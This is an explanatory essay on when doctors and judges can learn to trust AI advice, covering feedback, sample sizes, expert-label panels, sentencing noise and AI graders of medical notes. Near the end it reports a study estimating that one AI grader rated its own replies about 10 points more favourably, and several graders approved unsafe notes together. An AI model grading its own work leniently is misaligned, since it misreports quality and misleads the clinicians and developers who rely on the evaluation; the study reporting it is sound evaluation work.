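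A hospital story shows how badly things can go when only the last condition fails. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells it from the medical author Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a New York physician was famous for predicting typhoid fever before anyone else could detect it, by feeling patients' tongues. The predictions kept coming true because the physician's hands were carrying the infection from patient to patient. The physician got plentiful, clear feedback, but every case strengthened a false belief.

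The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it connects outcomes directly to the judgements that led to them. Hogarth and colleagues later made the distinction more exact. An environment is kind if the cases people learn from match the cases where they apply the lesson, apart from random differences, and wicked if the two differ systematically.

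In one example, a manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test, and so never sees how the low scorers would have performed. If new employees also get excellent mentors, they do well partly because of the mentoring, which makes the test look more predictive than it is. Learning can be difficult even in a kind environment, because a test may be only loosely related to performance. More cases help with the resulting random error, but the manager would learn nothing about low scorers by hiring a thousand more high scorers.

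In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival traditions, asked when professionals should trust their intuition. Klein had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had studied people's errors, but they agreed on two conditions. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning that cues people could notice have stable relationships to what happens next. Second, people must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Feeling confident does not show that these conditions hold, because people cannot reliably tell their correct intuitions from their faulty ones.

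Knowing when to trust AI advice is a separate skill from diagnosis or sentencing, so the two conditions apply to it separately. There must be some sign a doctor could notice when the system is wrong, such as an unusual drug in the patient's history, and the doctor must find out often enough which advice was wrong. If wrong advice looks just like right advice, the doctor can learn from experience how often the system is right, but not which recommendations to override.

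### From X-rays to prison sentences

Kahneman and Klein describe medicine as an environment of fairly high validity. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which listed professions where experienced people performed well and others where they performed poorly. Physicians were on both lists because they are skilled at some tasks and not at others. Court judges were only on the second. Whole professions are too broad a category for judging AI advice, and the four kinds of work below differ in the feedback people get after a decision.

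Radiologists can learn well from experience when another test soon settles the question. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* reports an experiment in which 125 interns in the Netherlands diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. Some got no feedback, some learned whether they were right, and some also learned why the correct diagnosis was correct. They all then diagnosed ten more X-rays without feedback. The researchers measured how closely confidence tracked accuracy with R², which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.05 for interns who had received no feedback, 0.12 for those who had learned whether they were right, and 0.19 for those who had also learned why. So feedback helped, although the relationship remained weak. The researchers already knew the correct diagnoses, whereas a working radiologist learns the answer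 only if somebody orders another scan, operates or follows the patient, and a borderline case may have no answer to find.

In emergency medicine, the correct diagnosis often becomes known within days, but in another department. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* notes that feedback on outcomes varies widely between specialties and that emergency work makes learning from it particularly hard. In a survey of staff in Germany's emergency medical services, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 47% said they often or very often wondered what a patient's final diagnosis had been, and 95% said they would use an official way to find out. People who answer such a survey may be more curious than their colleagues, but the remedy is fairly clear. A hospital can make it easier to learn from experience by sending the diagnosis back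 to whoever saw the patient first.

No such remedy exists for bail, because judges never find out what the people they detain would have done if released. Hogarth and colleagues describe a related problem called the hot stove effect, in which people avoid something that hurt them once and so never learn that it is usually safe. A judge who follows advice to release someone, and then hears that the person committed a robbery, may start to reject such advice and so lose chances to see it turn out well.

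Sentencing is the most wicked of the four, because even an offender's later conduct cannot show whether the sentence was right. Judges get clearer feedback from appeal courts, and there is good evidence that they respond to it. *Feedback and Learning* (Bhuller and Sigstad, 2025) studied Norwegian courts, which assign cases at random to trial judges and then to appeal panels. Some panels reverse more sentences than others, so a judge's chance of a reversal depends partly on luck. After a reversal, judges changed how likely they were to impose prison in later cases. This feedback teaches judges what appeal courts will accept. A Malaysian magistrate who noticed that sentences based on AI advice usually survived appeal could expect similar sentences to survive too, but would not know whether the advice was right.

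### How many disagreements it takes

Even in a kind environment, one person may see too few cases to learn whether to follow an AI system's advice. Suppose a doctor and the system each answer the same yes-or-no question about every patient. Only the cases where they disagree can show which is better. If the system is right in 60% of those cases, always following it would be better than always overriding it, but if it is right in 50%, either policy would do equally well.

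Over 20 disagreements, a system that is right 60% of the time when it disagrees will be right 12 times on average, and one that is right 50% of the time will be right 10 times. Chance can easily hide this difference, because the 60% system has about a one in four chance of being right 10 times or fewer, and the 50% system has about the same chance of being right 12 times or more.

Researchers usually plan a study so that a system no better than a coin has only a 5% chance of seeming different from one (the significance level). They also want a real difference of a given size to have an 80% chance of showing up (the power). The number of disagreements needed to tell 60% from 50% is then

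n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In 194 disagreements, a coin flip would be right 97 times on average, with about a 5% chance of being right fewer than 84 or more than 110 times. The 60% system would be right about 116 times on average, with about an 80% chance of being right more than 110 times.

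A doctor who disagrees with the system twice a month, and always learns who was right, would need 97 months, or about eight years. If the doctor learned who was right in only half of the disagreements, it would take sixteen years. Few AI systems stay unchanged for that long. If the developer replaced this one after two years, the doctor would have seen 48 disagreements and had less than a one in three chance of detecting its advantage.

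Larger differences take less time to detect. Telling a system that is right 70% of the time from a coin flip takes only 47 disagreements, or two years, but if the system is right 55% of the time, it takes about 780, or more than thirty years. These figures cover only the system's overall record, so a doctor who wanted to test it separately on older and younger patients would need that many disagreements in each group.

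This standard of proof is demanding, and a doctor can reasonably lean one way on less evidence. If the system has been right in 14 of 20 disagreements, it is sensible to follow it next time, but the doctor may feel too sure. Kahneman and Klein recall an early experiment in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experts in research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various studies needed. The experts answered by intuition and got it wrong, although they knew how to calculate the answer. A busy doctor who keeps no tally is unlikely to do better.

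### Doctors who could see the outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice that an AI system was wrong if they learned outcomes immediately. Its two experiments involved 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw this label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After all 60 patients, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

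The labels were useless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. The correct rating in the table is the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
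| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. A typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. Because the drug worked, 19 or 20 of the "high" patients would recover, but only 14 or 15 of the "low" ones. A physician who compared only treated patients would have seen evidence against the labels, because the recovery rate was around 70% in both groups.

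Chance may also have misled some of them. With so few patients, recovery rates for a physician's treated "high" and "low" patients would differ by chance by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time. But these differences would contradict the labels as often as they supported them, so chance cannot explain why the average rating was more than 18 points higher for "high" patients.

The second experiment is more troubling, because physicians rated a drug that did nothing as moderately effective, even for "low" patients. About 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered whether or not the physician gave them the drug. Physicians had typically seen about 16 "high" patients and 8 "low" ones recover after taking it. Vinas and colleagues think that people overestimate a treatment when they often see it followed by recovery, and neglect how many patients recover without it. Physicians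 who gave the drug to more "low" patients also tended to rate it more highly for them, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

People therefore need feedback to learn from experience, but feedback alone is not enough. These physicians saw an outcome for every patient within seconds, which is much better feedback than most clinics provide. To learn from these outcomes, they had to keep track of recoveries with and without the drug, separately for each label. The interns reading X-rays had an easier task, because their feedback gave them the right answer to each case.

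This result is harder to generalise because the patients were fictitious. The physicians had no symptoms, history or earlier knowledge of the disease to compare with the label, and nobody had told them whether the AI system had passed any tests. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI's labels may have been reasonable. That is a better defence of the physicians' decisions than of their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also had no group that saw the same labels from a human expert, so they do not show that AI made the problem worse. The same team had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public with labels not explicitly attributed to AI. In a real clinic, other information about the patient might expose a wrong label, but doctors would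 also see fewer outcomes, wait longer for them and find them harder to interpret.

### The same accuracy under two names

Doctors can also trust useful AI advice too little. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and then estimated the chance again. The result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test strip, for some doctors chosen at random, and from a hypothetical AI tool for the others. Huang and colleagues told both groups that their method would detect 80% of infections and correctly rule out infection in 60% of patients without one.

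A doctor whose initial estimate was 50% should therefore have raised it to 67% after a positive result and lowered it to 25% after a negative one, whether the result came from a dipstick or the AI tool. On average, doctors changed their estimates by about 18 percentage points after a dipstick result but only about 11 after an AI result. About a third of the AI group barely changed their estimates in most of their cases, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. The doctors who did use the AI tool responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but they gave too little weight to its negative results, which were more informative. As a result, doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative result if it came from the AI tool.

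Some of this caution would be sensible. Danish doctors have used dipsticks for years, but they had only a claim about the AI tool's accuracy to go on. The tool also drew on the patient's medical history, part of which the doctors had already considered, so a careful doctor might have adjusted their estimate less to avoid counting the same facts twice. But these doctors did not seem to reason this way. In a later part of the experiment, Huang and colleagues showed everyone an AI result and a dipstick result together, and told some doctors that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick into account. Those doctors changed their estimates about as much as the doctors who were told the two results were independent.

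A general warning to trust AI less might have helped the physicians who relied on worthless labels, but it would have made the Danish doctors' underuse of the AI tool worse. Experience could in principle correct both mistakes. With urinary infections, doctors can check the tool's advice relatively quickly, since a culture takes only two to four days. But a doctor who ignores the tool has little reason to compare its results with the cultures. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people who misunderstand how a tool works are unlikely to correct themselves through feedback. Their experiment did not test this, because the doctors never learned whether the patients had infections.

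### Why an explanation is not a check

When no outcome is available, a doctor might hope to judge AI advice by the reasons given for it. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this with 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. For each of 15 questions from a bank of exam cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, one of which was right, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and divided the points again. About half of the students, chosen at random, also saw an explanation of the advice. The advice was right for 73% of the questions in the bank.

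| Average probability given to the correct drug | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, all students | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong, all students | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. The AI was right 73% of the time, so the students gained about 3 points overall (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). A more accurate model would increase the average gain if the two effects stayed the same.

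The balance is much less favourable when the student and the AI disagree, as the last two rows of the table show. An explanation then gained about 14 points if the AI was right and lost about 14 if the student was right. Explanations therefore help in disagreements only if the AI is right more than about half the time, and a doctor could need years of known outcomes to establish whether it is.

Telling students how uncertain the AI was did not protect them from explanations of wrong advice. When the AI gave percentages for its top two drugs, these explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points. When it named a single drug, they lowered scores by 3.1 points, a drop small enough to be chance. Experienced doctors might resist a bad explanation better than students do, and real prescribing rarely has a single correct answer, as an exam question does.

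Khanna and colleagues explain their results by pointing out that a language model generates its explanation from the same information it uses for its recommendation, without access to the correct answer. In their mathematical model, they assume that explanations are equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong. The students' behaviour fits that assumption but does not prove it.

One of the questions was about a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack. His LDL cholesterol was slightly above the target and his triglycerides, another blood fat, were much too high. The AI gave 70% to a statin and 30% to fenofibrate, and explained that statins should take priority in patients at very high risk. A student could compare the blood results in the explanation with those in the question to check whether the AI had misread any. But the student had to decide whether the statin should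 take priority, and the explanation could not confirm that the AI was right about this.

Evidence can serve as a check on AI advice only if it could contradict that advice. A urine culture can, because the AI system's recommendation doesn't affect whether bacteria grow. An explanation the system generates to support its recommendation will rarely contradict it, unless the explanation reveals a factual error. A judge might find, for example, that a sentencing program's explanation mentions a conviction that belongs to someone else. But if all the facts were correct, a persuasive argument for a ten-month sentence would still be poor evidence for it, because the program might have produced an equally persuasive argument for nine months.

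## Agreement among experts as a substitute for the truth

When no outcome can show whether an AI system's advice was right, researchers usually ask experts for the answer and score the system against it. Different experts may give different answers, so careful researchers ask several and combine their opinions. The combined answer is usually better than one person's, but less so if the experts tend to be wrong about the same cases.

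### Turning opinions into labels

Majority vote is the simplest way to combine expert judgments. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its developers tested it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. A four-to-three vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, so the labels don't show which photographs were difficult.

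Experts can also discuss a case until they agree, as the breast pathologists and the German radiologists did. Discussion helps when one expert has overlooked something that another can point out, but it can also give the most senior or confident person more influence than their accuracy justifies. Some researchers send disputed cases to an adjudicator, an extra expert whose answer becomes the label. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this answer is only one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have sided with the other expert.

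In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to give more weight to the more accurate experts without knowing the right answers. Their method starts with a rough answer for each case, such as the majority vote. It uses those answers to estimate how often each expert misses a disease or reports one that isn't there. It then recalculates the answers, giving the more accurate experts more weight, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

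This works because experts' rates of agreement with one another contain information about their accuracy. Suppose radiologist A is right 95% of the time and radiologists B and C are each right 60% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike, and that their errors are independent. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 59% of cases. A and C also agree in 59%, and B and C in 52%. A researcher who knows only these three rates can work backwards. Let c be twice a radiologist's accuracy minus one, so that c is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For any two radiologists, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their c values. Therefore

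c(A)² = (0.18 × 0.18) ÷ 0.04 = 0.81,

which gives c(A) = 0.9 and an accuracy of 95%, provided that A does better than guessing. Now suppose that half of the patients have a tumour, and that A sees one on a scan where B and C do not. A majority vote would label the scan healthy, but the weighted calculation gives an 89% chance of a tumour.

Researchers can also use the whole spread of opinion as the label. If three of five radiologists see pneumonia on an X-ray, the label is 60%, and a system scores well if its own probability is close to 60%. These "soft" labels preserve the disagreement, but five opinions measure it only roughly. If 60% of all radiologists would see pneumonia on an X-ray, a panel of five would split exactly three to two in favour only about 35% of the time. A soft label also measures opinion among radiologists, so a patient whose X-ray divides the panel three to two does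 not necessarily have a 60% chance of pneumonia.

### When the panel is divided

Elangovan and colleagues study how a new expert, as good as those on the panel, would score on the same test. They treat each answer as the toss of a weighted coin. If 90% of experts agree on a typical case, the newcomer will match the majority 90% of the time and has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100. If only 60% agree, the newcomer will match the majority 60% of the time, and that chance falls to about 1 in 60,000. Guessing on yes-or-no questions scores about 50 on either test, so an equally skilled expert's advantage over guessing shrinks from 40 points to 10.

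Small advantages take many cases to detect. Telling a 60% success rate from a coin flip takes about 194 cases, as it did for the doctor who wanted to know whether to follow an AI system. If the panel were nearly always unanimous, so that an expert matched it 97% of the time, six cases would be enough.

Elangovan and colleagues checked this reasoning on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labelled every X-ray, and three others had read them separately. The researchers gave the X-rays to several AI models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, both since superseded. The table shows how often each matched the majority of the five radiologists on whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker.

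| Panel members who agreed | X-rays | Three other radiologists, average | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models seem almost as good as radiologists on the X-rays that divided the panel, but they are 26 points worse on those where the panel was unanimous. A hospital that tested the models only on difficult X-rays might conclude that they were nearly ready to use.

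The results for enlarged hearts look even more striking but are less reliable. Elangovan and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of true findings that a reader detects with the share of the reader's findings that are true. Over all 500 X-rays, Gemini 3 scored 0.66 and the radiologists 0.68. On the 162 X-rays where the panel was unanimous, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. But the panel had found an enlarged heart in only about 6 of those 162, so a few mistakes could change the score a lot. Gemini 3's accuracy on the same X-rays was 91%, and the radiologists' was 98%.

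The main proposal is to report results separately for each level of expert agreement, along with the number of cases, the number of experts and the share of positive cases at each level. *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* (January 2026), the first version of the paper, calls this breakdown critical when overall performance falls below 80%. Researchers would need several expert opinions on every case, which is expensive.

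This is a sensible way to avoid overrating a weak system, but five experts can be unanimous by luck. If 80% of radiologists would see a disease on an X-ray, all five members of a panel will see it about a third of the time, so some contested cases will be counted as certain. The proposal also helps little with the cases where doctors most want advice. A system might be better than radiologists at reading the X-rays that divide them, but a score based on their majority vote could not show it.

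Elangovan and colleagues argue that soft labels have the same weakness, because an individual expert's yes or no on a divided case still looks random. This seems right for a single yes-or-no answer. A system that gives probabilities could do better than guessing by learning, over many cases, which X-rays split radiologists evenly and which do not, though it would still be predicting radiologists' opinions.

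### Errors that experts share

Pooling opinions removes errors only if the experts make them independently. Suppose each pathologist is right on 80% of slides. If their errors are independent, the majority in a panel of three is right on about 90% of slides, and in a panel of five on about 94%. If they all make the same mistakes, a panel of any size is right on only 80%.

Real panels are probably somewhere in between. For example, one slide in ten might have a misleading appearance that fools every pathologist, while each independently gets 89% of the others right. Each pathologist would then diagnose about 80% of all slides correctly. The majority could never be right on more than 90%, however large the panel. The panel would be unanimously wrong about the misleading slides, so anyone who treated unanimity as certainty would be most confident about those mistakes.

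Shared errors can do even more damage to the method of Dawid and Skene. Suppose radiologists B and C, who are each right 60% of the time, trained under the same teacher and now agree in 80% of cases instead of 52%. Each still agrees with A in 59% of cases. The same calculation now puts B and C at 89% accuracy and A at only 62%, although A is right 95% of the time. The method assumes that experts who agree do so because they are right, so it overestimates the accuracy of B and C, who often make the same mistakes.

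A study of animal X-rays broke the condition more obviously, because the AI system's own readings helped set the answers it was scored against. The study compared a commercial program with 11 veterinary radiologists on X-rays from 40 dogs and 10 cats, and concluded that the program did almost as well as the best of them. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) point out in their commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* that a finding counted as normal or abnormal according to the median opinion of the radiologists who had read that case (fewer than six on average) and the program itself. The study did not check these answers against surgery, tissue samples or later outcomes.

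Suppose four radiologists and the program vote on each finding, and the majority answer counts as correct. Whenever the radiologists split two to two, the program casts the deciding vote, so it is always scored as correct. If all five voted by flipping coins, the program would match the majority 69% of the time instead of 50%.

Joslyn and colleagues rightly call it circular to score the program against a vote that includes its own, but the radiologists were scored the same way. In the coin-flipping example, each radiologist would also score 69%. The circularity therefore inflates everyone's score and does not by itself favour the program. Removing only the program's vote would have given the radiologists an advantage. It would be fairer to score each reader, human or AI, against the others' votes alone, although this would still miss errors that the readers shared.

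The answer key also made high scores easy to get. It counted 84% of the findings as normal, so a reader who called everything normal would have scored 84%, and one of the radiologists did not do significantly better than that. The program detected only 69% of the abnormal findings. Joslyn and colleagues add that 50 animals were too few to establish that the program was as good as the best radiologist, since a study that small could easily miss a difference by chance.

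### Five AI tools at one hospital

AI tools that score well against expert labels can also disappoint when the study design has no obvious mistake. *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) examines why the five AI tools mentioned earlier all disappointed managers at a major US hospital, although each had scored well against labels from qualified experts.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". Know-what is the answer an expert gives, such as "likely cancer", which a developer can store as a label. Know-how is what the expert does to reach that answer and deal with doubt, such as comparing older scans, examining the patient or ordering another test. The tools had learned from the answers but had none of these ways of handling uncertainty.

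The clearest example is a breast cancer tool, which the researchers also describe in MIT Sloan Management Review. It labelled single mammogram images "likely cancer" or "likely benign". The developers made the answer key by asking a panel of radiologists to judge the same single images. The tool outperformed every expert in the study, and the result made headlines. The hospital's managers were shocked to learn where the labels came from, because no radiologist there would confirm a diagnosis from one image. The proper check is a biopsy and the patient's long-term health. If a biopsy isn't advisable, radiologists compare many images, including ultrasound, over several appointments and consider the patient's age and family history.

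A tool can beat every radiologist on such a test by learning to imitate the panel. Suppose each radiologist reads about 80% of single images correctly and their errors are independent. The majority of three is then right about 90% of the time. Another radiologist of the same ability would agree with that majority in 74% of cases, while a tool that imitated it perfectly would agree in 100%. The tool's advantage is partly real, since it is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 80%. But it applies only to reading single images on their own, which radiologists don't do in practice. With the older images, the ultrasound and the examination, the same radiologist might be right 95% of the time.

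Other factors, such as different patients or scanners, could also have lowered the tools' performance, and observing five tools at one hospital can't separate these causes. The study is better evidence that expert labels can leave out most of what experts do than that these omissions explain every failure. Because of the mammogram case, the managers decided to work with the hospital's own data scientists on a new tool with better labels.

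### Measuring noise in sentencing

Experts can disagree by years on how long a criminal sentence should be. Researchers call the unwanted part of this disagreement "noise", meaning the scatter of judgements around their average. "Bias" is the error the judgements share, or the distance from their average to the right answer.

Noise, the scatter in people's judgments of the same case, can be measured without knowing the right answer. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein compare this to looking at the back of a shooting target. The holes show how widely the shots are scattered, but nobody can tell whether they are centred in the right place without seeing the bullseye. Researchers can measure noise among judges by giving them identical case files and comparing the sentences. Because the files are identical, any differences must come from the judges.

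In their classic study, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States identical reports on a set of defendants and asked what sentences they would impose. In an extortion case, the harshest sentence was 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient was three years and no fine. The judges had only paper files. A real hearing might have narrowed or widened their differences, but it is hard to believe that it would have removed a gap of 17 years.

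Sentences vary partly because some judges are harsher than others in every case, and partly because judges disagree about which cases are worse. Suppose one judge gives 12 months for a burglary and 24 for a fraud, and another gives 24 and 36. The second judge is consistently a year harsher, which a court could correct by asking for shorter sentences. A third judge who gives 24 months for the burglary and 12 for the fraud is as severe as the first on average but ranks the crimes in the opposite order. Asking this judge to be more or less lenient wouldn't change that ranking.

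Some of this scatter may be acceptable if a case has more than one deserved sentence. If any term between 24 and 36 months would be deserved, neither 25 nor 35 is a mistake. It still seems unfair for one defendant to serve ten months more than another only because a different judge was on duty. Scatter can therefore be a reason to change a system even if nobody can identify a single wrong sentence.

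### Closer to the average judge

It is easier to measure how much decisions vary than how accurate they are, and one recent study tried to infer accuracy from variation. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. Some prompts included examples, and others told the model to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did.

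The study uses the judges' average as a benchmark because the correct sentence is unknown. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were. The study concludes from this that the models are "closer to any plausible ground truth" and that, with suitable prompts, they can sentence more accurately than human judges.

The inference is tempting because an average of 123 opinions seems a better guide than one opinion. To test it, suppose there is a correct sentence, T. A judge picked at random imposes a sentence S, and the average over all judges is M. The judge's error can be split into two parts:

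S − T = (S − M) + (M − T).

Squaring both sides gives

(S − T)² = (S − M)² + 2(S − M)(M − T) + (M − T)².

Now average over all the judges. The middle term disappears, because M − T is the same for everyone and the differences S − M average out to zero. The average of (S − M)² is the variance, which is the square of the spread (the standard deviation). So

expected squared error = variance + bias².

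Suppose the correct sentence is 24 months, and the judges' sentences average 36 months with a standard deviation of 12. A judge's expected squared error is then 12² + 12² = 288. The table compares this with three hypothetical AI models, each with a standard deviation of 2 months.

| | Average sentence | Spread | Average squared distance from the judges' mean | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
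| Judges | 36 | 12 | 144 | 288 |
| Model A | 36 | 2 | 4 | 148 |
| Model B | 42 | 2 | 40 | 328 |
| Model C | 30 | 2 | 40 | 40 |

All three models are much closer to the judges' mean than a typical judge is, so all three would pass the study's test. Model A is more accurate than the judges because it has the same bias and less noise. Model B is less accurate than the judges because its extra six months of bias outweigh its consistency. Model C is far more accurate than any of them, but it is as far from the judges' mean as model B is, so that distance can't show whether a model is better or worse than the judges.

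The ranking is the same without squaring the errors. If the judges' sentences follow a bell curve, a judge is wrong by about 14 months on average, model A by 12 and model B by 18.

Part of the inference is valid. If a model's average sentence equals the judges' average, the model has the smaller expected squared error whatever the correct sentence is, because the bias is the same and the model's variance is smaller. If the averages differ, the model is still more accurate when its average is closer to the correct sentence than the judges' is, and it can be more accurate even when its average is somewhat further away. Model B is more accurate than the judges if the correct sentence is above about 27 months and less accurate if it is below. So whether model B is closer to "any plausible ground truth" depends on whether 24 months is plausible, and someone who thinks the judges are far too harsh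 would say that it is.

Asking more judges would not show whether their average sentence is right. If sentences have a standard deviation of 12 months, the average of 123 judges would typically be within about a month of the average of all similar judges. But if judges as a group are a year too harsh, the average of a thousand of them will still be about a year too harsh.

A pilot study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), makes it more likely that AI models resemble model A than model B. The sentences that language models proposed correlated strongly with those that courts had imposed, and the results were consistent across repeated runs and different models. The models' sentences were also about as severe as the judges', which correlation alone would not show, because a model that added six months to every court sentence would still correlate perfectly with the courts. If these results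 hold more widely, such models would reproduce the courts' average severity, including any bias in it, with less scatter.

Courts could also reduce noise without AI by averaging the sentences that several judges chose independently. With four judges, the expected squared error in this example would be 144 + 144 ÷ 4 = 180, and matching model A's 148 would take 36 judges. No court could assign 36 judges to each case, so a consistent model has a practical advantage. But if thousands of courts adopted the same model and it resembled model B, all of them would be too harsh by about 18 months.

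### AI graders of medical answers

Experts are also expensive in medicine, and AI systems now write far more than doctors can read. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million medical consultations a week. Developers therefore use language models to grade what other models write, usually against criteria that clinicians set. These graders are another substitute for expert agreement, so someone has to check how closely they agree with experts and whether their errors are independent.

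*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message, which often removed facts needed for a safe answer. Four AI models replied to the shortened conversations. Four AI graders, from the same four companies, then judged whether each reply recognised that something was missing or gave a confident answer anyway.

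The choice of grader changed the results. As the only grader, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, which made it the second safest of the four models. The other three graders put the figure at 30%, which moved it to third. GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient grader of other models' replies. After adjusting for this leniency, Afrasyab estimates a bias of about 10 percentage points towards its own replies, although with so few replies this could be chance.

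Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, then rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or what the graders had decided. The stricter independent clinician approved 52% and the other 70%, while the AI graders approved between 66% and 84%. All four AI graders approved 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected 8 of those.

Those 8 replies suggest that the graders share errors. The stricter clinician rejected 24 replies, and by that standard the four graders wrongly approved 17, 16, 12 and 9 of them. If their errors had been independent, all four would have approved only about 2 of the 24. The more lenient clinician rejected 15 replies, and all four graders approved 5 of those, although only about 1 unanimous approval would be expected if their errors were independent. Some replies may have been hard to judge, and the two clinicians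 disagreed about 13 of the 50. But a hospital should not treat approval by four AI graders as four separate checks.

AI graders are especially poor at noticing what a text leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They corrected notes on medical consultations against the transcripts and used the corrected notes to build 500 pairs, each with one intact note and one containing a single error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. A grader was right if it gave the flawed note a lower score, so guessing would be right half the time. Eight versions of the grader were right in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

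Fox and colleagues think the AI grader misses omissions because they leave nothing in the note for it to examine. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several runs did not solve the problem. Detection improved when the AI listed the facts in the conversation and then checked whether each was in the note. The best version of this method still detected only 37% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6% of intact ones. Doctors may not have this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians noticed omissions about as often as other errors.

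Doctors' notes are not a reliable answer key, so Fox and colleagues had to correct them first. They compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one important discrepancy, most often a missing fact. A concise note can leave things out for good reasons, so not all of these were failures of care. But a developer who treated the notes as ground truth would penalize an AI system for including facts the clinician omitted.

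In an example Abou Mrad and colleagues gave in November, a patient is told to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, but the AI-drafted note leaves this out. The omission could hurt the patient, yet a grader might pass the note because the grading criteria don't mention follow-up instructions. Adding that criterion may not be enough, given Fox and colleagues' results.

A high rate of agreement with clinicians can hide a grader's failure to detect unsafe notes. Suppose a grader and a group of clinicians each check 100 notes for an emergency instruction. The grader passes 5 notes that the clinicians judge unsafe and flags 5 that they judge safe, so they agree on 90% of the notes. If the clinicians judged 50 notes unsafe, the grader detected 90% of those. If they judged only 5 unsafe, it detected none, even though the agreement rate is the same. Researchers therefore need to report how many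 unsafe notes the grader missed, as well as how often it agreed with the clinicians.

How to handle disagreement among clinicians depends on the question. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend resolving any disagreement about whether a note contains the emergency instruction, because that question has a definite answer. Whether a note is complete enough is partly a matter of judgement, so they would keep the clinicians' different answers and report where the AI grader falls within their range. The same distinction would make sense in sentencing, where judges can settle a dispute about a defendant's criminal record but may reasonably differ about how much weight to give it.

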